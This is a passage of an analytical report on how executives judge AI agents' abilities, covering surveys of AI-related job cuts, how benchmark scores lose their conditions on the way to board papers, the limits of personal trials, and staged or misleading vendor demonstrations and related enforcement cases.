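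The NBER survey's results are hard to reconcile with Davenport and Srinivasan's finding that 60% of companies had already cut jobs. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. A company that cut staff before adopting AI could truthfully answer that AI adoption had not affected its employment, so the NBER survey may miss some of the anticipatory cuts that Davenport and Srinivasan asked about directly.

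But 60% seems too high for companies in general. Layoffs attributed to AI made up only 4.5% of US job losses in 2025, according to the Challenger figures that Angelo cites. The NBER survey included many small companies, but that doesn't easily explain the difference, because the researchers gave companies with more employees more weight in every country except Australia.

### Mercer's 99%

Mercer, a consulting firm that advises companies on their workforces, surveyed about 12,000 executives, HR leaders, investors and employees online in September and October 2025 for *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), published by its parent company, Marsh. Only 825 of the respondents were senior executives, according to NDTV, and 99% of these executives expected AI to lead to at least some headcount reduction within two years.

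NDTV overstated this by presenting it as almost every employer planning to cut jobs. An executive who expects AI to eliminate three jobs out of ten thousand, while the company hires fifty people elsewhere, can agree that there will be "at least some" reduction. The NBER survey asked about the total number of employees instead, and only 26% of executives expected AI to lower it over three years.

*Investors Say Companies Combining Human and AI Capabilities Gain a Competitive Advantage*, the press release for Mercer's survey, reports that 65% of executives expected their companies to retrain or redeploy 11% to 30% of their staff within two years because of AI, but only 32% believed their workforce could combine human and machine capabilities well.

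### Signs of restraint

*Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an October 2025 survey in which Goldman Sachs asked more than 100 of its investment bankers about their corporate clients. The bankers said 11% of those clients were cutting jobs because of AI, rising to 31% among technology, media and communications companies. Nearly half of the bankers said their clients used AI mainly to raise productivity and revenue, while a fifth said clients used it mainly to cut costs.

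Bankers often hear about clients' plans early, but they don't run these companies and may not know why a department shrank. They also forecast much bigger changes than they reported so far, expecting clients' headcount to fall by 4% within a year and 11% within three.

KPMG, another consulting firm, found still more restraint early in 2026, when only 9% of US chief executives planned AI-related job cuts for the year. Another 55% expected AI to increase hiring and 36% expected no change, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). KPMG surveyed only 100 executives, all from companies with revenue above $500 million, according to AI Productivity's *KPMG Survey*. The previous summer, 35% of chief executives worldwide had told KPMG they planned AI-related reductions in some areas. That question covered the next two to five years and the later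 one only 2026, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that executives had changed their plans.

In a larger survey by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, 20% of 1,200 chief executives expected AI to reduce hiring, down from 46% in 2024, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*.

Executives' expectations seem to have shifted again later in 2026, at least in Britain. In October, 52% of finance chiefs there told Deloitte that they expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms* (2026). In November, Tilo's *Only 5% of leaders expect AI to hike headcount* (2026) reported a survey in which 5% of leaders expected AI to add jobs over the next two years, compared with KPMG's 55%. Agents had become much better by then, so executives who expected AI to replace staff in October 2026 had more evidence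 for it than those who expected it a year earlier.

### Why the surveys disagree

Most of the headline percentages count different things:

| Survey | Who answered | When | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | 825 senior executives | September–October 2025 | Executives expecting at least some headcount reduction within two years | 99% |
| Goldman Sachs | More than 100 of its bankers | October 2025 | Clients cutting jobs because of AI | 11% |
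| Davenport and Srinivasan | 1,006 senior executives | December 2025 | Companies that had cut jobs in anticipation of AI | 60% |
| NBER | Nearly 6,000 senior executives | November 2025–January 2026 | Executives reporting any past effect of AI on employment, up or down | Under 10% |
| Duke | 734 financial executives | November 2025–January 2026 | Executives describing roles that AI had replaced or would replace | 44% |
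| KPMG | 100 US chief executives | January–February 2026 | Executives planning AI-related job cuts in 2026 | 9% |
| Deloitte | UK finance chiefs | Published October 2026 | Executives expecting AI to reduce headcount | 52% |

All these surveys depend on what people say about their own companies or clients. To report AI's effect on employment, an executive has to imagine how many people the company would employ without it, which nobody can observe. There is also some doubt about who is answering. Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of participants in research they cite. Their own US and UK respondents are unpaid, and the organisers confirm their positions by telephone. The Duke survey also has an established panel, though only 24% of its members answered the questions about AI. Davenport and Srinivasan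 don't explain in their press release how they recruited their executives.

Most of the surveys with alarming headlines come from organisations with something to sell. For example, WRITER (2026), which sells AI agents, announced that 60% of companies plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI. A customer who believes this has a reason to buy WRITER's product. But commercial sponsors don't all exaggerate job cuts. KPMG and EY sell advice on AI, and they published some of the most reassuring figures. The NBER and Duke surveys deserve the most trust because their organisers publish the questions and methods and have checked respondents' earlier forecasts against what happened.

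In these surveys, "AI" also covers much more than agents. The Duke questionnaire defines it as machines "capable of replicating human behavior and intelligence", and its examples include robotics, speech recognition and chatbots. In the NBER survey, 69% of companies used some form of AI, but only 41% used language models to generate text. In late 2025, KPMG (2025) found that 26% of organisations had deployed agents, while 64% had changed their approach to entry-level hiring, so at least some had changed their hiring without having deployed agents.

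Companies that invest in AI usually plan to keep people involved. *The AI and labor landscape 2026*, a study for S&P Global (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), found that only 22% of AI projects were meant to run without human intervention. Among organisations, 24% named headcount reduction as an aim of their AI projects, compared with 64% that named more efficient processes.

Finally, executives don't always carry out their plans. In a 2026 survey of chief executives by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, 43% planned to reduce junior roles, up from 17% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. Many of those plans could still change, since 67% of companies were still mainly planning or piloting AI and 53% of chief executives thought it was too early to judge the return. US employers announced 44% fewer job cuts between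 January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). That total includes cuts made for any reason and excludes unfilled vacancies, so AI may still have reduced employment, but widespread layoffs did not happen as soon as some executives predicted.

### Ahead of results, but not always ahead of benchmarks

The surveys give good evidence that executives expect much more from AI than it has done for their companies so far. It's less certain how many have acted on that expectation.

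The jobs executives expected AI to replace were mostly not the ones on which agents had scored worst, so none of this shows that executives were defying benchmarks. Baslandze and colleagues counted how often executives described AI as replacing or enhancing work in each occupation. Replacement was twice as common as enhancement for office and administrative support, which includes bookkeeping and customer service, while enhancement was ten times as common as replacement for architecture and engineering. RLI includes architecture but leaves out bookkeeping and customer service, so its 2.5% score did not contradict the most common expectation. AI was already doing far better on GDPval's office tasks.

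The contradiction is clearer for some other jobs that companies cut. In the S&P Global study, 7% of the roles that companies had cut because of AI were in design and creative work. RLI's results contradict those companies' expectations if they thought agents would take over whole design projects in 2025, but not if they only expected the remaining designers to work faster.

None of these surveys appears to include a question about what evidence executives had seen, so the results can't show which executives ignored it. None of the 19 questions in the Duke questionnaire mentions benchmarks or other tests of AI, and neither do the questions that Yotzov and colleagues published. The closest is a Duke question for companies that had not invested in AI, and there was no similar question about how companies that had invested knew what the technology could do. Of the companies that had not invested,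 42% answered that the technology was not yet mature enough and 33% that they lacked knowledge of what it could do.

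## How a benchmark result reaches the person who decides

The surveys didn't ask executives what evidence they had seen, but we can also follow particular scores and check which details are still reported at each step. An evaluator publishes a result, and a developer may put it in a launch table. Journalists, analysts and consultants then write about it. Finally, a manager who wants to buy the product (the internal sponsor) puts a number in a paper for the board. Along the way, writers can leave out the type of task, the scaffold, the budget, the margin of error, the failures and the date. The public steps can be traced, but there is much less evidence about what happens inside companies.

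### One result, three percentages

When the Center for AI Safety published Fable 5's first Remote Labor Index (RLI) score in July 2026, people had judged only 218 of the 240 projects. The US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Three percentages followed from this:

- 35 of 218 judged projects passed, or 16.1%, the score that the Center first published.
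- 35 of 240 is 14.6%, the score if Fable 5 had failed every missing project.
- 38 of 240 is 15.8%, the score that Scale Labs now lists.

Fable 5 therefore seems to have passed three of the 22 missing projects. According to 新智元, the Center had said that these were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels. That made 16.1% a reasonable estimate at the time.

The Decoder and 新智元 both explained the missing projects in their articles. A short Chinese news item, DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), did not explain them. None of the three headlines included any of the test's conditions.

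| Outlet | Headline, in short | Missing projects explained? | Critic agent mentioned? | Budgets given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | AI agents complete 16% of freelance jobs | Yes | Yes | No |
| 新智元 | Fable 5 is 2.5 times as good as GPT-5.5 at earning money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DoNews | Fable 5 sets a record of 16.1% | No | No | No |

The evaluator also shortened the result. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #76*, that Fable 5 had "completed 16.1% of RLI projects successfully", although it had completed 14.6% of them at that point.

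This omission did little harm, since the worst case was only 1.5 percentage points lower. Sampling error is a bigger problem. With 240 randomly drawn projects, the 95% confidence interval around 15.8% would run from about 12% to 21%. None of the three articles gives such a range, and Scale Labs notes on its leaderboard that there is no confidence interval for the automation rate.

Headlines that changed what the score measured did more damage. 新智元's headline is about earning money, but the 2.5 is a ratio of projects completed. RLI measures the dollar value of successful projects separately, and Fable 5 had three times GPT-5.5's budget. Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* (2026) gets the arithmetic right, but RLI covers only some kinds of freelance work. Inbenta sells software that automates customer conversations, and its article includes an invitation to schedule a demo.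 RLI excludes customer service, so the score is not evidence about that kind of product.

Writers also copy one another's wording. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the best score had "more than quadrupled" in under eight months. The Decoder, 新智元, Inbenta and the newsletter Import AI (2026) all repeated this, although they also reported that the score rose from 2.5% to 16.1%, which is more than sixfold. DoNews gave the correct multiple in an item labeled as written by an AI model.

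Earlier reports distorted RLI in other ways. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University article, reported the first result as a 97% failure rate on "real remote work tasks", again omitting the limits on the kind of work. A business newsletter, *What the 2.5% Success Rate on the Remote Labor Index Means* (2026), described the projects as worth thousands of dollars and taking hundreds of hours. The average project actually cost $633 and took 29 hours, and the typical one was much smaller. A reader who believed the newsletter might have concluded that agents failed only at very large jobs and that the company's own smaller jobs were safe to hand over.

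### Thirteen wins out of fifteen

The organisations behind RLI at least weren't selling the models they scored, but a developer launching a model chooses which tests to include and which rivals to show. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, found that one of the two new Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's November launch table.

That count is correct but needs several qualifications. Some of the wins belong to Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, so most companies can't buy it. Several lines have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so it couldn't win those comparisons. In one cybersecurity test, the labs used different tasks.

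The models also ran at different effort settings, which control how much computation a model spends on a task. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an AI's code changes are good enough to merge into a real software project, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "Xhigh" effort and Carbon scored 41.1% at "Medium". Fable 5.2 may well be better at programming, but these scores can't show how much better.

Cost also depends on the effort setting. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at High effort. At Max it cost $44.70 and scored lower than it had at the cheaper Xhigh setting. Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, scored nearly the same at Max as Fable 5.2 did at High, but cost $12.82 per task. A sponsor could easily quote Fable 5.2's 49.1% score alongside the $6.72 cost, even though the score comes from Xhigh and the cost from High.

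The headlines referred to a different price, the price per token. Franzen's cites a 20% cost reduction, and Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, cites "a lower price". The price per token did fall by 20%, but the cost per task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and Fable 5.2 can use a great many. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks the model at Max effort first of 74 for intelligence in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Each task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54, which makes it also the most expensive of the 73 models ranked on cost.

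The previous release produced two opposite messages about cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis's finding that it cost 20% more per task at Max effort. Both can be true because typical workloads and Max effort are different conditions. But a finance director whose company spent $100,000 on Fable 5 would budget $75,000 after reading the first and $120,000 after reading the second.

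Some headlines feature a testimonial instead of a score, such as TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Franzen also quoted customers' praise, but told readers that Anthropic had selected it and suggested things they could measure themselves, such as how often someone has to redirect the agent. Franzen added that Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work. None of these headlines mention that recommendation, though for many buyers it is the most useful fact about the launch.

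Anthropic publishes the conditions behind its benchmark results in a system card, a technical report on each model, but the one for Fable 5 runs to more than 250 pages. The details can also change after the first articles appear. Two days after releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on one benchmark, according to the changelog in the *System Card* (2026).

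### What analysts and consultants add

An analyst can put back the limits that a headline leaves out. Hinchcliffe wrote *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) for chief information officers two days after the Fable 5.2 launch. The article gives the model's 41.3% on RLI and explains that this does not mean 41.3% of jobs will disappear, that the task sample is restricted, and that the recent pace of improvement may not continue. Executives would be well informed if they read the whole article, but not if they remembered only the title and the number.

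Other advisers rely too heavily on a single score. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, reviewed Fable 5 on launch day and highlighted its score of 29.3% on the harder part of FrontierCode, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. It called this "the number that should drive a deployment decision" because the task is realistic. Fable 5's lead is a strong argument for choosing it if a company has already decided to give its programmers an AI model. But a score of 29.3% is also a strong argument against letting an agent change the company's software unattended.

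People who work with benchmarks seem to understand this difference. The 19 people Hardy and colleagues interviewed in September 2024 used benchmarks to tell which of two models was better. Academics mostly accepted the scores as a measure of research progress. People in product and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions, partly because the tests had poorly defined goals or didn't resemble how people would use the model. As a warning, Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which performed as well as its accuracy against experts' labels had suggested.

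Which model ranks first depends on the test. Astra beats Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but loses by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but described it as bad at software engineering. A company that bought the overall winner to write software would have chosen badly on either test. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2's RLI score alone establishes that it can do previously impossible tasks, but he still uses Opus 5.5 for most things and finds that model better for editing (*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

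Some benchmarks don't deserve much trust. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Margins of error and dates are easy to lose even when the evaluator supplies them. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 75.5% ± 4.7 on APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and legal work, and Opus 5.5 a score of 73.5% ± 4.9. A headline would probably put Sonnet 5.5 first, but the ranges overlap too much to settle the order. In February 2026, the best score was 30%. Mercor has since revised the benchmark, so better models may not account for all of the rise, but a board paper that still used the February figure would badly understate what agents can do.

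### The board paper

Someone inside the company has to reduce all this to a paragraph. Suppose a head of operations who wants to buy an agent writes in November 2026, "The leading AI now completes 41% of professional projects, up from 2.5% a year ago, and its price has just fallen by 20%."

All three figures are real. But the 41% applies to a set of freelance projects that are mostly visual or audio work, which this department may not do. The 2.5% came from a different agent in a weaker set-up, so the rise isn't all due to better models. The 20% is a cut in the price per token. The sentence also leaves out the 59% of projects that the model failed, and the cost of finding out which ones.

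A sceptical finance director could write an equally selective paper by quoting UNU's 97% failure rate without its date. In both cases the board would have trouble spotting the problem, because the paper it received would omit the conditions behind the result.

Benchmark results now also reach decision-makers through AI tools. In a 2025 survey by the software company Responsive, 80% of business buyers in the technology industry used generative AI at least as much as traditional search when researching vendors, according to EMARKETER's *Most B2B buyers are evaluating AI products without formal steering committees*. If asked, a chatbot can find the original report and explain its limits, but it can also summarise an item like the one from DoNews, which omitted those limits.

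### The executive's own trial

Many executives can skip the intermediaries and try a chatbot themselves. One advantage over a board paper is that the evidence is current. An executive who spent an afternoon with Fable 5.2 in November 2026 would have a better idea of its abilities than one who had read only that agents complete 2.5% of projects.

But a trial can easily mislead. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking the model to create the most impressive thing it could for the newsletter's readers. It produced a video on the first attempt, with no further guidance, and Mollick judged the result to be at a human expert's level. But the request let the model choose the task, and customers don't let a company do only what it is best at. Mollick calls the model's ability "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. These gaps no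 longer appear as simple errors, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder to notice in an afternoon's trial.

A few successes also say little about the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds at all n tasks in a trial, and the tasks are independent and drawn at random from one kind of work. The lowest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

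p = 0.05^(1/n)

- 5% after one success
- 74% after ten successes in a row
- 95% after 59 successes in a row

Even 59 successes are evidence only about the kind of work in the trial. A person who writes an excellent contract summary can probably also follow a filing system and notice when a page is missing, because people tend to learn these skills together. The same inference is much less safe for AI models, which acquire their skills differently. The Center for AI Safety found that current models could finish some coding projects in minutes but couldn't playtest a real-time game, which many teenagers could do.

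Executives are likely to try AI on tasks from their own work, which makes this worse. That work involves a lot of reading, writing and summarising, and AI is unusually good at these. An executive who is impressed by a chatbot's memo and concludes that an agent could run the design department is generalising from one of AI's strongest areas to one of its weaker ones.

Executives may also be poor judges of work outside their own field. In one RLI project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. Fable 5's version looked far better than those from earlier models, but on closer inspection the Center for AI Safety found the prongs that hold the stone unprofessional. A jeweller would probably notice the prongs, but a chief executive might well approve the picture.

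A trial can also make AI look worse than it is. A chatbot without access to the company's files, or an old free version, may fail at a task that a current agent with a good scaffold would do easily. An executive who gives up on AI after such a trial has also generalised too far.

### Buyers with their own tests

A company may have good reason to ignore public benchmarks altogether. If it processes invoices, it wants to know how an agent handles the company's suppliers, software and rules. If it has tested the agent on a fair sample of past invoices, a leaderboard of animation projects adds almost no useful information. Public scores can at most help it decide which agents to test.

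Successful teams often work without benchmarks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users, 14 of them in full production and six in pilots. They also surveyed people working on 86 such systems. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams did no formal benchmarking. Few existing benchmarks fitted their work, and new ones were hard to build. They relied on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a system. To choose a model, they tried the strongest ones available and kept whichever did best in their own system.

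This is good evidence that an agent can be useful without a benchmark to support it, but weaker evidence for replacing people. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate the output. Agents that served customers usually assisted human experts, who made the final check.

A/B test results also come too late for some decisions. A team can run the test only once it has a working system and users, but an executive may have to decide before then whether to sign a contract or freeze hiring. Pan and colleagues studied teams whose agents had reached real users, and they found many of these teams through their own networks and events. Companies whose agents never reached users may have tested them differently, or not at all.

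Before it buys, a company can test AI models on its own work, as Epoch AI did. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that the research institute does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged their work by the standard expected of human staff. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

That 65% is the share of the grading criteria that the models met, but a board could take it to mean that AI can do two-thirds of the institute's work. None of the newer models that Hong reported on in November, including the two that lead Epoch AI's public index, met the standard for an employee. An internal test measures the organization's own work, but its score could mislead a board as easily as a public one if nobody explains it properly.

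Epoch AI had the skills to do this because it evaluates models professionally. Hong and colleagues say the work took more effort than most standard benchmarks do. The people Hardy and colleagues interviewed said that even internal tests built for a specific task often proved inadequate.

Nobody seems to have counted how many buyers have a good internal test, but the available evidence suggests many don't. For *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 employees responsible for buying AI in seven US cities. Some felt unprepared to interpret vendors' performance figures. Some vendors cited trade secrets to avoid basic questions about how well a system worked or what data it was trained on. Many AI products never went through a competitive purchasing process, where the city could have demanded evidence, often because they were free or cost too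 little to require one. The study covers many kinds of AI besides agents, and companies follow different purchasing rules from cities, but a company department can also buy a cheap subscription without a competitive process.

Responsive surveyed 350 business buyers at organisations that issue at least ten requests for proposals a year, so they are probably more experienced than most buyers. Only 28% had an AI review board or steering committee examine AI products before purchase, making this the least common form of internal review. The figure doesn't show how many ran tests, since testing and committee review can each happen without the other. EMARKETER suggested readers could use the low figure to "justify keeping your evaluation process agile" instead of setting up large committees.

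## Vendor demonstrations compared with controlled evaluations

If a company doesn't test agents itself, its executives may see one at work only in a vendor demonstration. Because the vendor chooses which tasks and runs to show, they may learn very little about how often the agent succeeds, even if the vendor is honest.

### How sellers prepare a demonstration

Suppose a company sells an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders. The sales team picks a batch of tidy invoices from a single supplier and loads it into a test account with no missing records. In rehearsal the agent fails on a date format, so someone adds a line to its instructions. The team records ten attempts, picks the best one, and cuts 20 minutes of waiting from it. The recording doesn't show that an engineer approved a login request halfway through.

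Most of these steps are sensible ways to explain a product, but each differs from what happens in a controlled evaluation.

| Step | Vendor demonstration | Controlled evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | The seller picks something the agent does well | The organisers fix a sample of tasks before the first run |
| Data | Clean files in a specially prepared account | Files as they arrive in ordinary work, including faulty ones |
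| Rehearsal | On the task the audience will see, with fixes after each failure | On separate practice tasks, with no changes afterwards |
| Choice of run | The best one | All of them count |
| Editing | Cuts remove waiting, retries and errors | Full logs, with times and costs |
| Human help | Often goes unmentioned | Against the rules, or on record each time |

Prepared data can matter as much as anything else in the table. In *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, the advertising lawyer Mon describes a smart refrigerator whose maker said it "automatically recognizes" the food inside. It recognised 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. A demonstration that used only those foods, stored that way, could have gone perfectly without revealing these limits.

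### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the invoice agent succeeds on 25% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one clean run in ten rehearsals is:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

The chance that the agent succeeds five times in a row is:

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

The seller can therefore almost always record a success with an agent that will almost always disappoint a customer who needs it to work every day from Monday to Friday.

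The recording also does little to distinguish this agent from a much better one. The table compares this agent with one that succeeds on 90% of attempts.

| What the audience sees | Chance with the 25% agent | Chance with the 90% agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of ten runs, which succeeds | 94% | Almost 100% | 1.06 |
| A single run, with no selection, which succeeds | 25% | 90% | 3.6 |
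| Five runs, with no selection, which all succeed | 0.1% | 59% | About 600 |

The ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours the better agent. A ratio of 1.06 should hardly change anyone's mind, while a ratio of 600 should persuade almost anyone who had thought the two agents equally likely.

Attempts at the same task are rarely independent. An agent that can't read a certain file format will fail on that file every time. An average success rate of 25% can therefore come from an agent that succeeds a quarter of the time on every task, or from one that always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If p is the chance of success on one task, and p varies between tasks, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a randomly chosen task is the average of 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ over all tasks. The chance of succeeding on all of five attempts is the average of p⁵.

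| How the 25% average arises | At least one success in ten attempts | Five successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| p is 25% on every task | 94% | 0.1% |
| p is 50% on half the tasks and zero on the rest | 50% | 1.6% |
| p is 100% on a quarter of the tasks and zero on the rest | 25% | 25% |

In the last case, rehearsing a task the agent can't do is useless, so the seller has to switch tasks. Trying ten different tasks once each gives a 94% chance of finding at least one that works, and the agent will then do that task in front of customers every time. Repeating a live demonstration five times therefore rules out a lucky run, but not a carefully chosen task.

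Benchmarks that allow one attempt per task, such as RLI, can't distinguish these cases either. They estimate the average success rate across tasks, but don't show whether an agent that completed a task once would complete it again.

Fixing the agent between rehearsals also makes the attempts dependent on one another. Each fix raises the success rate on the demonstrated task but may not raise it on the customer's other work.

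### Two videos

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the AI seemed to respond to speech and live video. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google had used still images and typed prompts instead.

- Gemini appeared to work out what a rubber duck was made of after hearing it squeak. A typed prompt had described the squeak.
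- It appeared to follow a ball hidden under moving cups. Google had told it where the ball was and given it pictures of the cups changing places.
- It appeared to invent a geography game. The prompt had supplied the rules, and the user had given examples of right and wrong answers.

Google had disclosed some of this. Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* reports that the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", but that viewers had to click "more" below it to find a note about reduced delays and a link to further explanation. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video by saying that "all the prompts and the model responses are real". Her statement doesn't address the main criticism, that the real prompts made the tasks much easier than they looked.

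The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, opened an inquiry into a Google video demonstrating Gemini. Google unlisted the video in September 2024, nine months after releasing it, and NAD did not rule on the merits, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024). The video was misleading, but the model could do roughly what the explanation described.

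The second video, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", showed an agent working on a job from Upwork. The start-up Cognition launched the agent, Devin, in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer" and said it had "completed real jobs on Upwork", according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*. The software developer Carl Brown replied with a video arguing that Devin had not completed the advertised task and had generated errors in its own code, TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* reported.

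Cognition had also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the real software issues in SWE-bench. This was about three times the previous best, but Devin still failed on about six issues out of seven. An executive could have learned more about Devin's reliability from that score than from the video.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes how a team at the research lab Answer.AI tried Devin on its own work. The first two tasks went well, and if the team had stopped there, it would have reported a success rate of 100%. After a month and 20 tasks, it had three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. The team found no pattern that would let it predict which tasks would succeed.

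TweakTown's headline figure of 85% counts the inconclusive results as failures. The sample is also small. If the tasks had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 3% to 38%. They weren't, and one turned out to be impossible. But Husain and colleagues list every task with its result, so readers can judge the evidence.

An engineer at Liquid AI had a similar experience. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports that Devin fully completed only the simplest of ten tasks and partly completed one other. Four months later, the same engineer was much more positive. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) describes Devin as the equivalent of three to five interns per engineer, although it still fails when tasks become slightly more complex. The limit is about five because a person has to finish Devin's work. Devin could therefore be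 worth its $500 a month without being able to replace an engineer.

This evidence concerns Devin in 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. It still shows how much a demo video can overstate what a product can do.

### Hidden workers and false claims

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. For the first version of Presto's own technology, workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, they still entered about 70%. One executive complained internally that Presto hadn't disclosed that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

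Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed purchases on retail websites. The SEC (2025) alleges that he gave one investor a success rate of 93% to 97% when contractors were completing virtually every order by hand. It also alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and that the engineers had a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's later orders promptly.

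Before investing $4 million, one fund had an employee buy something through the app, and the purchase appeared to work. A test under a false name would have avoided the VIP treatment, but it might well have succeeded too, because contractors also handled ordinary customers' orders. To discover the problem, the fund needed to know who was completing the orders. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told people the data was a trade secret (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

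Staged demonstrations are not new. *The First Real Test*, a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes a promotional video from the truck maker Nikola in which a prototype seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill.

The SEC (2026) also charged Nathan Fuller, who had allegedly raised $12.3 million by promising to trade cryptocurrency with AI bots. His sales material included a YouTube video that supposedly demonstrated the trading, according to AltsWire's *SEC Charges Texas Man With $12.3 Million Crypto Trading Fraud*. The SEC alleges that he spent only about 3% of the money on cryptocurrency and used no bots to buy it.

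In 2024 Apple advertised AI features for the iPhone 16 as "available now" when some were still months away. Mon reports that in May 2026 the plaintiffs in a class action over the advertising asked a judge to approve a $250 million settlement. Business buyers face the same problem when a seller demonstrates a feature that isn't yet in the product.

The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that made claims without adequate tests. In 2024 it alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector was 53% accurate in independent tests on general writing. Both companies settled.

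These cases range from flattering editing to crime, and it would be unfair to treat them all as fraud.

| Case | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Devin video | Public dispute | No official finding |
| Gemini video | Industry inquiry, with no ruling on the merits | Google unlisted the video |
| Apple | Class action | Proposed $250 million settlement |
| DoNotPay and Workado | FTC allegations | Settlements |
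| Presto | SEC findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied | Order to stop, but no fine |
| Fuller | SEC charges | Allegations only |
| Nate | SEC and criminal charges | Saniger pleaded not guilty |
| Kubient | SEC charges and a guilty plea | Prison sentence for the former chief executive |

The SEC found that Presto had misled investors, but the provision it applied covers negligence as well as deliberate deception, so the finding alone does not show intent. The case involving Kubient, an advertising technology company, is the only one in the table with a conviction. The SEC alleged that Kubient's former chief executive had fabricated results for an AI product, while prosecutors described the related criminal case as an accounting fraud. In mid-2026, Quinn Emanuel described Saniger's case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement.

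Regulators are unlikely to warn a buyer in time. The SEC's order came 20 months after the last misleading statements it attributed to Presto, and its charges against Saniger came more than two years after Nate had closed. Securities law also protects a company's investors rather than its software customers. These cases don't show how common staged demonstrations are, because regulators look for suspicious companies instead of checking a random sample.

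### When one success is good evidence

Agents can do some kinds of work well even when their average score is low. Their few RLI successes in October 2025 included logos and sound effects. For a company that needed only sound effects, a few good examples would have been a better guide than the average.

One success can be enough for some decisions. If a bank wants to know whether criminals could use agents to open fake accounts, it should worry even if the agents fail 19 times out of 20, because criminals can keep trying. But the same agents would be useless for processing real customers' applications unattended.

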